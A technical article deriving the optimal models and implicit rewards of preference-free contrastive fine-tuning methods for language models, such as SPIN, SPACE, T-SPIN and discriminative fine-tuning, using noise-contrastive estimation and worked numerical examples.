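# What implicit reward a contrastively fine-tuned language model learns

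## Contrastive training, energy-based models and implicit rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further so that it responds in a particular way, usually on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Preference-free contrastive fine-tuning adds negatives, which are responses from another source, such as the model's own samples, altered copies of the demonstrations or responses to other prompts. The model learns to separate the demonstrations from the negatives. The method is preference-free because no person or model compares two responses and picks the better one, as happens in preference training.

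The implicit reward of a fine-tuned language model is defined by comparing it with a fixed reference model, usually the model from which training started. For any response, divide the probability the fine-tuned model gives it by the probability the reference model gives it, take the logarithm, and multiply by a scale factor. If the fine-tuned model makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, for example, its implicit reward is the scale factor times log 10. The quantity is called a reward because it plays the same part in certain formulas as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is a number that measures how good an action was.

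### Supervised and contrastive fine-tuning

Write x for a prompt and y for a response, which is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. A language model π produces the tokens one at a time, each conditional on everything before it, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Let p(y | x) be the demonstration distribution, the distribution of responses that the model should imitate. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the demonstrations. This average is the sum of the entropy of p, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p ‖ π), which is the average under p of log(p/π). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest exactly when π equals p.

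In practice, training stops before that point. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Further supervised fine-tuning on the same data left its benchmark scores flat or lower, although its responses were still visibly worse than the demonstrations. For example, one prompt asks for the most popular form of transportation for commuters in Southampton. The demonstration answer is that buses have historically been the most popular, with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data. The model answered that 55% of commuters use cars and 23% use public transport.

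Supervised fine-tuning on this example raises the probability of the answer about buses. Probabilities sum to one, so something else has to fall, but nothing in the loss singles out the answer about cars. A contrastive loss contains both. It uses a score f(x, y) and rewards a gap between the demonstration y and the negative y′:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))))

The loss shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. With this loss and fresh negatives from the model in each round, Chen and colleagues raised the model's average on a public leaderboard of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The loss doesn't depend on the facts about Southampton, so it would have been the same if the percentages had been accurate and the remark about buses wrong.

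### Energy-based models and the partition function

What does the score f converge to? The answer comes from work on energy-based models. Such a model gives each response a number E(x, y), the energy, and converts energies into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)) over every possible response y′

Low energy means high probability. The sum Z(x) is the partition function, and it has a different value for each prompt. This format is useful because E can be any function, such as a neural network that takes in a complete response and outputs one number. The drawback is that Z(x) is hard to compute. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, and computing the sum requires the energy of each. The sum must be computed again for each new prompt, and also after every training step, since training changes the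 energies.

Sampling does not solve the problem. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that each step of fitting the energy by maximum likelihood lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the current model. Drawing those samples usually takes a long chain of small random changes to a candidate.

An ordinary language model avoids this difficulty because it normalises each token's probabilities over the vocabulary, a sum of 50,000 terms, and the product over tokens then sums to one over all sequences. It is an energy-based model whose energy is −log π(y | x) and whose partition function is 1. The difficulty returns if the model is reweighted by multiplying each π(y | x) by the exponential of some score, because the total is no longer one and we have to divide by a new Z(x). Dai and Du call the result a residual energy-based model,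 and the reward formula further on has the same form.

Adding the same number c(x) to the energy of every response to a prompt x multiplies both exp(−E) and Z(x) by the same factor, so no probability changes. This prompt-dependent shift doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it can affect comparisons between prompts.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) fits a probability model without computing Z(x), by training a classifier to tell data from noise. Here the demonstrations are the data, and the negatives are noise drawn from a distribution q(y | x). Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) explain in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that if we know q and how the data differ from q, we can work out the data distribution p. NCE expresses this difference as a density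 ratio, the probability of a response under one distribution divided by its probability under another.

In the binary form, the classifier sees one response at a time. Take K negatives for every demonstration, mix them, and pick one response at random. Before looking at it, the odds that it is a demonstration are 1 to K. After looking, Bayes' rule gives

P(demonstration | x, y) = p(y | x) / (p(y | x) + K q(y | x))

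The logit, which is the log of the odds, is therefore

log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] − log K

Ordinary logistic regression finds this function. If the classifier outputs probability s for some response, that response contributes −p log s − K q log(1 − s) to the expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = Kq/(1 − s), and the only solution is the probability above, s = p/(p + Kq). The best classifier's logit is therefore the log of the density ratio, log(p/q), minus log K, where K is the number of negatives per positive.

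To recover an energy-based model, one writes the logit as −E(y) + c − log q(y) − log K, where c is a free parameter that replaces −log Z. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough function, −E + c becomes the normalised log p, even though the procedure does not impose normalisation. Maximum likelihood cannot treat c as a free parameter, because raising c would increase the likelihood of every data point without limit. In the classifier, raising c also makes the negatives more likely to be classified as demonstrations, which increases the loss on them. The proof requires q to be positive wherever p is. For example, the method cannot recover p if the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative numbers.

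That result covers a single distribution with one constant, but each prompt x has its own Z(x). *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) showed that the binary form is still consistent, meaning it converges to the right answer as data grow, if the score is flexible enough to absorb log Z(x) for every x. Without that condition it can fail. The condition is demanding for a general score, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. An earlier language model by Mnih and Teh had, in principle, a separate constant for each context. They set all of these constants to zero and reported that this worked, but did not justify it.

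The ranking form does away with the constants. Hide one demonstration among K negatives and ask which of the K + 1 responses it is. If it sits at position i, the probability of the whole line-up is p(yᵢ | x) times the product of q(yⱼ | x) over the other positions. Every position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule, after dividing top and bottom by the product of all the q's, gives

P(position i) = [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] / Σⱼ [p(yⱼ | x) / q(yⱼ | x)]

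The model's own guess is exp(s(x, yᵢ)) divided by the sum of exp(s(x, yⱼ)), and the loss is minus the log of the probability it gives to the true position. The best score makes the two expressions agree for every line-up. That requires exp(s) to be proportional to p/q across the responses to a prompt, so

s(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is an arbitrary prompt-dependent shift. It cancels between top and bottom, and Z(x) cancels with it. Ma and Collins proved that the ranking form is consistent for any number of negatives, even one, whether or not the score can absorb log Z(x). What it gives up is the normaliser: as Dai and Du point out, anyone who wants actual probabilities from the fitted energy must estimate Z(x) separately.

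With a single negative, the ranking loss is −log σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. This is the contrastive loss from the Southampton example in different notation.

To illustrate the two optima with invented numbers, suppose that the Southampton prompt has only three possible responses, that the binary form uses four negatives per demonstration, and that the ranking score happens to be shifted by 5.

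| Response | p | q | p/q | log(p/q) | Binary logit | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer about buses | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 6.10 |
| Flat refusal to answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.00 | −1.39 | 5.00 |
| Exact percentages | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −3.00 | 3.39 |

All three binary logits are negative, even for the response most typical of the demonstrations, because negatives outnumber demonstrations. All three ranking scores are positive, but their sign is not meaningful either. The gaps between rows are the same in the last three columns. The refusal makes up 30% of the demonstrations but has a log-ratio of zero because it is just as common among the negatives. A density ratio measures how over-represented a response is among the demonstrations relative to the negatives, not how common or how good it is.

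### From a log-ratio to a reward

Reinforcement learning starts from the other end, with a reward r(x, y) that somebody has supplied. Maximising the expected reward alone would push the model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model π₀:

maximise: (average of r(x, y) under π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution in full, crediting earlier work for the result. Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and it becomes the average under π of

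log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

Now define Z(x) as the sum over all responses of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and move the reward inside the logarithm. The expression turns into

KL(π ‖ π₀ exp(r/β)/Z) − log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are equal. The best model is therefore

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

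This is a residual energy-based model: the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the model close to the reference. Computing the formula directly would require the intractable Z(x), but Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is a prompt-dependent shift. The remaining term, β log(π/π₀), is the implicit reward. Computing it takes only the log-probability of one response under two models, with no sum over responses. They also proved that rewards differing only by a prompt-dependent shift all lead to the same best model, so the shift can be dropped. If π₀ gives every response positive probability, exactly one reward in each such group has the form β log(π/π₀) for some model π.

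If the q column in the table above is the reference model, the p column is the trained model and β is 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.11, 0 and −0.16. As a check, multiplying each q by exp(r/β) gives back the p values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as preferred, using the implicit reward as the score in the pairwise logistic loss. This loss has the same form as ranking NCE with one negative, but the logistic function has a different justification in each setting. DPO assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards. In preference-free training with one demonstration and one negative, the logistic function follows from Bayes' rule and the way the pair was assembled.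 The preference-free version therefore has a firmer mathematical basis, but it describes where a response came from rather than its quality.

The difference between the two forms of NCE carries over to language models. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used responses with numerical ratings and derived DPO as a limiting case of their ranking loss. The optimum of that loss contains an arbitrary shift for each prompt, while their binary loss fixes the shift. They connect this with the familiar but odd fall in the preferred response's probability during DPO training. A ranking loss permits this fall as long as the other response's probability falls faster. Their evidence comes from models trained on ratings and preferences, so it is relevant to preference-free training only because the loss has the same form.

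### Where the ideas came from

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced the classifier method and applied it to models of natural images, where there are no prompts and only one partition function. The link to rewards came from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the cost an expert was minimising from the expert's behaviour. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noted that the maximum-entropy version of this problem is an energy-based model, in which the probability of a course of action is proportional to exp(−cost). They then built the cost into a classifier that separates expert behaviour from a generator's imitations. In 2018, Ma and Collins worked out what changes when every input has its own partition function, and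 in 2023 DPO used the language model's own log-ratio as the score.

In their 2016 construction, Finn and colleagues subtracted log q, the log-probability under the generator, inside the classifier. As a result, the cost learned at the optimum depends only on the expert distribution p and equals −log p, up to a constant. A plain classifier's score is log(p/q), which still depends on the negatives. The implicit reward instead subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, which may or may not be the source of the negatives.

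The formula for the implicit reward doesn't test whether training worked, either. As long as the reference model gives every response positive probability, any trained model is optimal for some reward, and β log(π/π₀) gives a value even if training went badly. So when a model has learned only to tell demonstrations from negatives, how much of that value comes from the demonstrations, how much from the choice of negatives, and how much from the reference model and from training that stopped early?

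## Deriving the reward each training loss aims at

We assume for now that training never stops early. We can then calculate the model each preference-free loss would produce, in terms of the demonstration distribution p, the noise distribution q and the reference model π₀. Substituting that model into the log-ratio gives the reward. The calculations also assume unlimited demonstrations and negatives for every prompt, a network that can represent any distribution over responses, and positive probability for every response under both p and q.

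We illustrate the algebra with an invented example in which a prompt has four possible responses and the negatives are sampled from the model as it was before training.

| Response | p | q | p/q | log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, polite | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| B: correct, curt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| C: wrong, polite | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| D: wrong, curt | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −1.79 |

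The wrong but polite response C has a higher log-ratio than the correct but curt response B, even though B is more common among the demonstrations. This is because training on the demonstrations has to raise the share of polite responses from 40% to 75%, but the share of correct ones only from 50% to 80%.

### SPIN and its scale

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the previous round's model supplies the negatives and also serves as the reference. The loss is the pairwise logistic loss on the gap s(x, y) − s(x, y′) between a demonstration y and a negative y′, with the score

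s(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / q(y | x)]

where λ is a positive scale. As in ranking NCE, the best score is log(p/q) plus a prompt-dependent shift c(x). Setting λ log(π/q) equal to that score, dividing by λ and exponentiating gives

π(y | x) = q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]^(1/λ) / Z(x)

Chen and colleagues prove the same formula. When λ = 1, q cancels and the best model is p. For any other λ, the best model equals p only if q = p.

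With λ = 0.5 the formula becomes p²/q, rescaled to sum to one, which gives 0.876, 0.065, 0.055 and 0.004 for A to D in the example. The model gives wrong answers 6% of the time, against 20% for the demonstrations, but it has also nearly stopped giving the curt correct answer. With λ = 2 the result is 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, which lies between q and p. A small λ exaggerates whatever separates demonstrations from negatives, and with λ = 0.1, a common setting in practice, A gets more than 99.999% of the probability.

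The reward isn't exaggerated in this way, because it includes the factor λ. At λ = 0.5 the four rewards are 0.74, −0.77, −0.65 and −2.15, which are the log-ratios in the table minus 0.36. At every λ, the gaps between rewards equal the gaps between the values of log(p/q).

SPIN runs for several rounds, and Chen and colleagues argue that the rounds lead to p. They prove that a model equal to p minimises the loss for any λ, and that for a model different from p there is some λ at which it does not. They conclude that the process naturally converges to p. Their own formula for the optimum implies a condition on this. Taking logs and subtracting log p gives

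log(π_new / p) = (1 − 1/λ) × log(π_old / p) + a constant for each prompt

So an exact round multiplies the error by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2 the error halves, and at λ = 1 it disappears. At λ = 0.5 the factor is −1, so repeated exact rounds would alternate between q and the probabilities 0.876, 0.065, 0.055 and 0.004. At λ = 0.1 the factor is −9, so the error grows. Exact rounds converge to p only if λ is above 0.5.

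In practice, a training round does not reach its optimum exactly. A model moving from q toward the exaggerated optimum can pass close to p and stop there, so at small λ the success of SPIN may depend on stopping training early.

There is a further complication in how Chen and colleagues ran the method. After the first round they combined fresh negatives with those of the round before, so the negatives came from two models while the reference in the formula is only the latest one. When the reference π₀ and the noise q differ, the same derivation gives

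π ∝ π₀ (p/q)^(1/λ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the latest model has already reached p, λ is 1, and half the negatives still come from the q in the table. The noise is then 0.40, 0.25, 0.175 and 0.175, and the optimum is about 0.75, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.01. The next round would pull a perfect imitator away from the demonstrations.

### SPACE

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, replaced the paired loss with binary NCE, again with the previous model as both noise and reference. With μ negatives per demonstration, the model's probability that a response is a demonstration is π/(π + μq), and the loss is

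−(average over demonstrations of log [π/(π + μq)]) − μ × (average over negatives of log [μq/(π + μq)])

The best classifier outputs p/(p + μq). For any μ, the two expressions agree only if π = p. The reward log(π/q) is then log(p/q), the last column of the table. This reward has no arbitrary additive constant, because adding a constant to every response's reward would multiply all the model's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to one.

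Although μ doesn't affect the optimum, it affects the route. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Differentiating the loss gives

−Σ w(y) × (p(y) − π(y)) × ∇log π(y), with w(y) = μq(y) / (π(y) + μq(y))

Wang and colleagues write p − q where this derivation has p − π. The two are equal at the start of a round, when π = q, but only p − π makes the gradient zero at their own optimum.

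The weight w is smallest where the model has moved furthest above q. Close to the optimum in the example, the weights for A to D are 0.25, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.86 with μ = 1, and 0.70, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.98 with μ = 7. As μ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the gradient becomes that of supervised fine-tuning. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) shows this for NCE in general. Using more negatives per demonstration therefore makes SPACE behave more like supervised fine-tuning, which it is meant to improve on.

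### Does SPIN's objective become vacuous?

Wang and colleagues justify SPACE by criticizing SPIN. They argue that as the model improves, its samples come to resemble the demonstrations, the gap between the two rewards closes, and SPIN's objective becomes constant. Any model would then be optimal. They use this to explain why SPIN's benchmark scores fell in later rounds.

This is correct for an identical pair, because when y′ = y the two scores cancel and the loss is log 2 for every model. But the demonstration and the negative are drawn independently, so they can differ even when their distributions match. If q equalled p in the four-response example, the two would be identical 42.5% of the time. Two independent answers of a few hundred tokens would almost never be identical.

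Consider a pair of different responses whose scores differ by d. When p = q, each of the two is equally likely to be the demonstration, so the expected loss is

½ log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(d))

This has its only minimum at d = 0, where it equals log 2. The best score is therefore constant across responses, which means that the new model equals the old one. For example, let p and q both be 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, with λ = 1. The loss is 0.693 if the model keeps these probabilities and 0.813 if it changes them all to 0.25. So even when p and q match, the logistic objective has a single optimum, which is p.

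Wang and colleagues would be right if the loss were linear. The linear loss is minus the score gap, and its expected value is the average score under q minus the average under p. If p = q, this is zero for every score. If they differ, the loss has no minimum, which is why Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses the linear version with a cap R on the size of the reward. The reward that minimizes the loss is then +R for responses that are more frequent in the demonstrations than in the model's samples, and −R for those that are less frequent. In the example, A would get +R while B, C and D would all get −R, so even their order would be lost.

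Part of the disagreement comes from notation. The SPIN paper applies the logistic function to the difference between the two scores, while the SPACE paper writes SPIN's objective as a difference of two losses, ℓ(s(x, y)) − ℓ(s(x, y′)). Averaged over independent draws, that expression is zero for every model once p = q, so the claim that the objective is vacuous holds for the formula as SPACE prints it. A recent survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), puts the difference inside the loss, as SPIN does. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SPACE by the same first author, also puts the difference inside the loss, but repeats the vacuity claim using the argument from identical pairs.

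SPIN was still unstable in their experiments. Near the optimum, the expected loss rises only as d²/8, but each pair still produces a gradient, and with finite data these gradients don't cancel exactly. The resulting noise, or the overshooting at small λ, would explain falling scores better than a constant objective does.

### T-SPIN's third sample

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN, which adds a third response y₀ to each pair, sampled from the initial model before any self-play. It also drops the reference, so the score is α log π(y | x), where α is a positive scale. One logistic term in the loss ranks the demonstration above a sample from the latest model, and a second, weighted by b, ranks that sample above y₀. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 by default. They set b to 0 in the first round, when the latest and initial models are the same, and to 0.1 afterwards.

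In the first round only the ordinary paired loss remains, so α log π = log(p/q) + c(x) and the optimum is

π ∝ (p/q)^(1/α)

This is the general formula with a uniform distribution as the reference. With α = 1, it gives 0.65, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.04 in the example. The wrong polite answer is more likely than the correct curt one, reversing their order in the demonstrations. If the negatives matched the demonstrations perfectly, the optimum would be uniform over all responses.

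From the second round on there is no simple formula. Let q₀ be the initial model. For two responses u and v, the loss places u above v with total weight

p(u) q(v) + b q(u) q₀(v)

and v above u with the same expression with u and v exchanged. The best score gap for that pair alone is the log of the ratio of the two weights. Gaps worked out pair by pair are generally inconsistent with each other, so the optimum is a compromise, which we can find numerically. Starting from the first round's 0.65, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.04, with b = 0.1, it is about 0.25, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.21. Without the third sample it would be exactly the initial model's 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. The third sample moves the optimum a little in the right direction, but nowhere near p. The steady improvement that Wang and colleagues report is thus unlikely to come from reaching the optimum of their loss.

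They removed the reference because they found that, for nearly half the training samples under SPIN, a response with a higher reward had a lower log-likelihood. They call this a misalignment between training and generation. It needn't be a defect, because SPIN's reward is a log-ratio, which doesn't measure how common a response is. In the example, a SPIN model that imitates p perfectly gives B a higher probability than C (0.20 against 0.15) but a lower reward (−0.41 against −0.29).

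### Discriminative fine-tuning

The methods so far use negatives as the other half of a comparison. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, use them to estimate a partition function. They give each response a score s, turn the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is a temperature, and maximise the probability of the demonstrations. If the score is log π, the loss for one demonstration is

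−log π(y | x) + τ log Σ π(y′ | x)^(1/τ), summed over every possible y′

At τ = 1 the sum is the total probability of all responses, which is one, so its log is zero and the loss reduces to supervised fine-tuning. At other temperatures the loss is lowest when π^(1/τ) is proportional to p, so π ∝ p^τ. With τ = 0.5 the example gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.12, which are flatter than the demonstrations. The noise distribution doesn't appear in the formula at any temperature.

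The sum over all responses can't be computed, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from negatives. They sample these responses from the base model, sometimes with an added instruction that it is an unhelpful assistant, and average π(y′)^(1/τ)/q(y′). Dividing by q corrects for how often each response is sampled, so the average converges to the full sum for any q that covers every response. With τ = 1 and π = p, the four terms in the example are 3, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.17, and their average under q is exactly 1. A batch of two or four samples will miss that value, and the log of a noisy average is also biased. Guo and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each prompt, and found that results got worse without it. In this method, choosing better negatives reduces the error in the estimate but does not change the optimum.

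Their cheaper variant, DFT2, drops the division by q and uses the log-probability per token as the score. They justify this by noting that a model's samples have similar log-probabilities per token. But the change alters the optimum. The loss is now

−(average of s over demonstrations) + τ log(average of exp(s/τ) over negatives)

Reweight q by exp(s/τ) and rescale the result to sum to one. Up to a constant, the loss is τ times the average of minus the log of this reweighted distribution over the demonstrations. It is therefore lowest when the reweighted distribution equals p, which requires

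s(x, y) = τ log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

So the optimum depends on q again. Since s is the log-probability per token, the model's total log-probability for a response is the response's length times this expression. If all four responses in the example were n tokens long, the optimum would be proportional to (p/q)^(nτ), which for long responses can be even more extreme than SPIN's optimum at small λ.

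### Implicit reward learning and the supervised gradient

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from inverse reinforcement learning. Each reward r determines a model π that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, of strength β, for departing from the reference model π₀. The method selects the r whose π gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. If r can be any function, π can be any model that is positive everywhere, so the best π is the demonstration distribution p, which is also the optimum of supervised fine-tuning. The corresponding reward is β log(p/π₀) plus a shift.

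What looks new is the gradient. In the version without a separate reward network, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning, it is

(average over demonstrations of ∇log [π(y)/π₀(y)]) − (average over the model's own samples of ∇log [π(ỹ)/π₀(ỹ)])

The reference doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it drops out of both averages. The average over the model's own samples is then

Σ π(ỹ) ∇log π(ỹ) = Σ ∇π(ỹ) = ∇ Σ π(ỹ) = ∇1 = 0

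A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the subtracted part averages to zero. What remains is the supervised gradient.

We can check this in the example by using A's logit (its score before normalisation) as the parameter. When the model equals q, a sample is A with probability 0.2, and the derivative of A's log-probability is 0.8. For any other sample, the derivative is −0.2. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

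The contrast does not cancel for a separate reward network, because the network's outputs are not normalised. The gradient then subtracts the average of ∇r over the model's samples, which equals β times the gradient of log Z(x) and is generally not zero. Li and colleagues also train such a network, for which the contrast is necessary. For the implicit version, they remark that parameterising the language model directly makes the formula the gradient of a supervised problem. This agrees with the calculation here, though they do not state that the contrast then cancels.

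If the model samples a new response at every step, the contrast adds variance to the supervised gradient, because the sampled response is independent of the demonstration given the prompt. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that the NCE gradient matches the likelihood gradient on average but may have a larger variance in a related setting, where the model is normalised and the noise distribution equals the data distribution.

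In practice the samples are stale. Generating text is slow, so Li and colleagues sample once and then take many training steps. After the first step the samples come from an older model q, and the average of ∇log π over them is no longer zero. With the plain difference of gradients, the model would then be climbing

0.40 log π(A) − 0.10 log π(B) − 0.05 log π(C) − 0.25 log π(D)

whose coefficients are p − q. This has no maximum, since it grows without limit as the probability of B, C or D goes to zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stale samples bias the gradient, and they bound the damage. With T rounds of sampling and K steps in each, the smallest expected squared gradient along the way is at most of order 1/√(TK) + 1/T. By their account one round of SPIN is the case T = 1, where the 1/T part doesn't shrink however long training runs. They also concede that the theory shows convergence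 only to a stationary point, and that it is unclear what the model converges to.

Their implementation avoids the runaway by passing the difference through the logistic loss, as SPIN does. At the start of a SPIN round, π equals q, so every score is zero and every pair has weight one half. Because the samples still come from the current model's distribution, their expected contribution to the gradient is zero, and the expected first step is λ/2 times a supervised step. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) found the same for binary NCE, where the expected gradient is half the likelihood gradient if the noise is a new copy of the model at every step. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) points out that with fixed noise the estimator is still valid, but its steps are no longer likelihood steps. A round of SPIN therefore begins as supervised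 fine-tuning, then departs from it as the model moves away from its own old samples and toward an optimum that depends on λ.

Supervised fine-tuning and contrastive training can also differ when data are finite. Li and colleagues give a case with three possible responses, a uniform reference and a single demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning puts all the probability on the demonstrated response. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, their method gives that response probability e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 0.79 when R = 2β, and leaves 0.11 for each of the others. This difference comes from the limit on the reward rather than from the contrast. A log-ratio is unbounded, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* notes that the original SPIN doesn't impose a limit either. Without a limit, a fully flexible model trained on one demonstration with the logistic loss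 would also end up giving that demonstration all the probability.

Contrast might help most in real networks, which are not fully flexible, because a sampled negative identifies a particular response that should lose probability. Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained small models on only the preferred responses from a preference dataset. On held-out prompts, the supervised model gave rejected responses a higher log-probability than preferred ones, while the models trained with their two methods did the opposite. In a second test, log(π/π₀) ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 42.6% of the time for supervised fine-tuning, 42.8% for SPIN and 55.6% for their method with five rounds of sampling. Contrast with samples from a single round barely changed the result, so the gain seems to depend on fresher samples. This is hard to square with the theory, because fresher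 samples bring the plain gradient closer to the supervised one. The logistic loss, which weights pairs unequally once the model differs from its reference, may account for the difference.

Li and colleagues come closest to a reply in their appendix, where they write that they did not expect to beat SPIN by much, since their method includes it as a special case, and that a main aim was to give contrastive training a theoretical foundation. That foundation is useful because it explains why a contrast appears at all when one learns a reward from demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the reward should differ from the one supervised fine-tuning would give.

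### The optima side by side

The last column of the table below gives the optimal probabilities of A to D. Supervised fine-tuning, SPACE, discriminative fine-tuning at τ = 1 and implicit reward learning with fresh samples all have the same optimal model, p, which does not depend on the negatives. SPACE's reward contains q only because the model that supplied the negatives is also the reference.

| Loss | Optimal model | Implied reward | Example |
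|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | p | β log(p/π₀) | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |
| SPIN: logistic loss on pairs, scale λ | ∝ q(p/q)^(1/λ) | log(p/q) + c(x) | 0.876, 0.065, 0.055, 0.004 at λ = 0.5 |
| SPACE: binary NCE | p | log(p/q) | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |
| T-SPIN, first round | ∝ (p/q)^(1/α) | α log π = log(p/q) + c(x) | 0.65, 0.15, 0.16, 0.04 at α = 1 |
| T-SPIN, later rounds | no simple formula | α log π | 0.25, 0.31, 0.23, 0.21 in round two |
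| Discriminative fine-tuning, score log π | ∝ p^τ | β log(p^τ/π₀) + c(x) | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 at τ = 1 |
| DFT2 | log π per token = τ log(p/q) + c(x) | τ log(p/q) + c(x), read per token | depends on length |
| Implicit reward learning, plain gradient, fresh samples | p | β log(p/π₀) | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Implicit reward learning, logistic loss, one round of samples | same as SPIN | same as SPIN | same as SPIN |

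## Establishing how much of the reward is identified

SPIN and SPACE both lead to the reward log(p/q), the log of a density ratio. Calling this a reward can mean three things. The weakest claim is that training identifies the density ratio, meaning that only one value is possible given unlimited data and the stated assumptions. The mathematics supports this, with some exceptions. A stronger claim is that log(p/q) is the reward the demonstrator was maximising while writing the responses. The mathematics supports this only under assumptions that the demonstrations can't test. The strongest claim is that the trained model now pursues this reward, but the mathematics gives no evidence that the model pursues anything.

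### What training fixes about the density ratio

A pairwise loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine a prompt-dependent shift in the reward. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scoring head on image captions without preference labels. They point out that, because of this shift, a score of 0.8 can mean different things for different prompts.

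A language model cannot represent just any shift. Its implicit reward is r = β log(π/π₀), so exp(r/β) equals π/π₀, and the average of this ratio under the reference is

Σ π₀(y | x) × π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) = 1

Because probabilities sum to one, the average is 1 for every prompt and every language model, even an untrained one. The shift is therefore a convention and is not learned from the data. In the four-response example, SPIN's optimum gives A a reward of 0.74 at λ = 0.5, 1.10 at λ = 1 and 1.34 at λ = 2, and these rewards come from the same demonstrations and negatives and differ only in the shift.

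The convention can mislead anyone who compares rewards across prompts. Suppose a demonstrator values every correct answer at 2 and every wrong answer at 0, β is 1, and training reaches its optimum. If the reference model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer gets an implicit reward of 1.18. If it answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time, a correct answer gets 0.19. The demonstrator values both correct answers equally, so the difference comes entirely from the reference model's accuracy on each question.

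Some losses, such as binary NCE, determine the shift of log(p/q). Li, Fan and colleagues scored each true caption against negatives from its own image and from other images in the batch, and the optimum they derive has one constant for all prompts instead of one per prompt. But p/q averages to 1 under q for every prompt, whether the demonstrations are good or bad. So even with the correct shift, we can't tell whether the demonstrations for one prompt are better than those for another.

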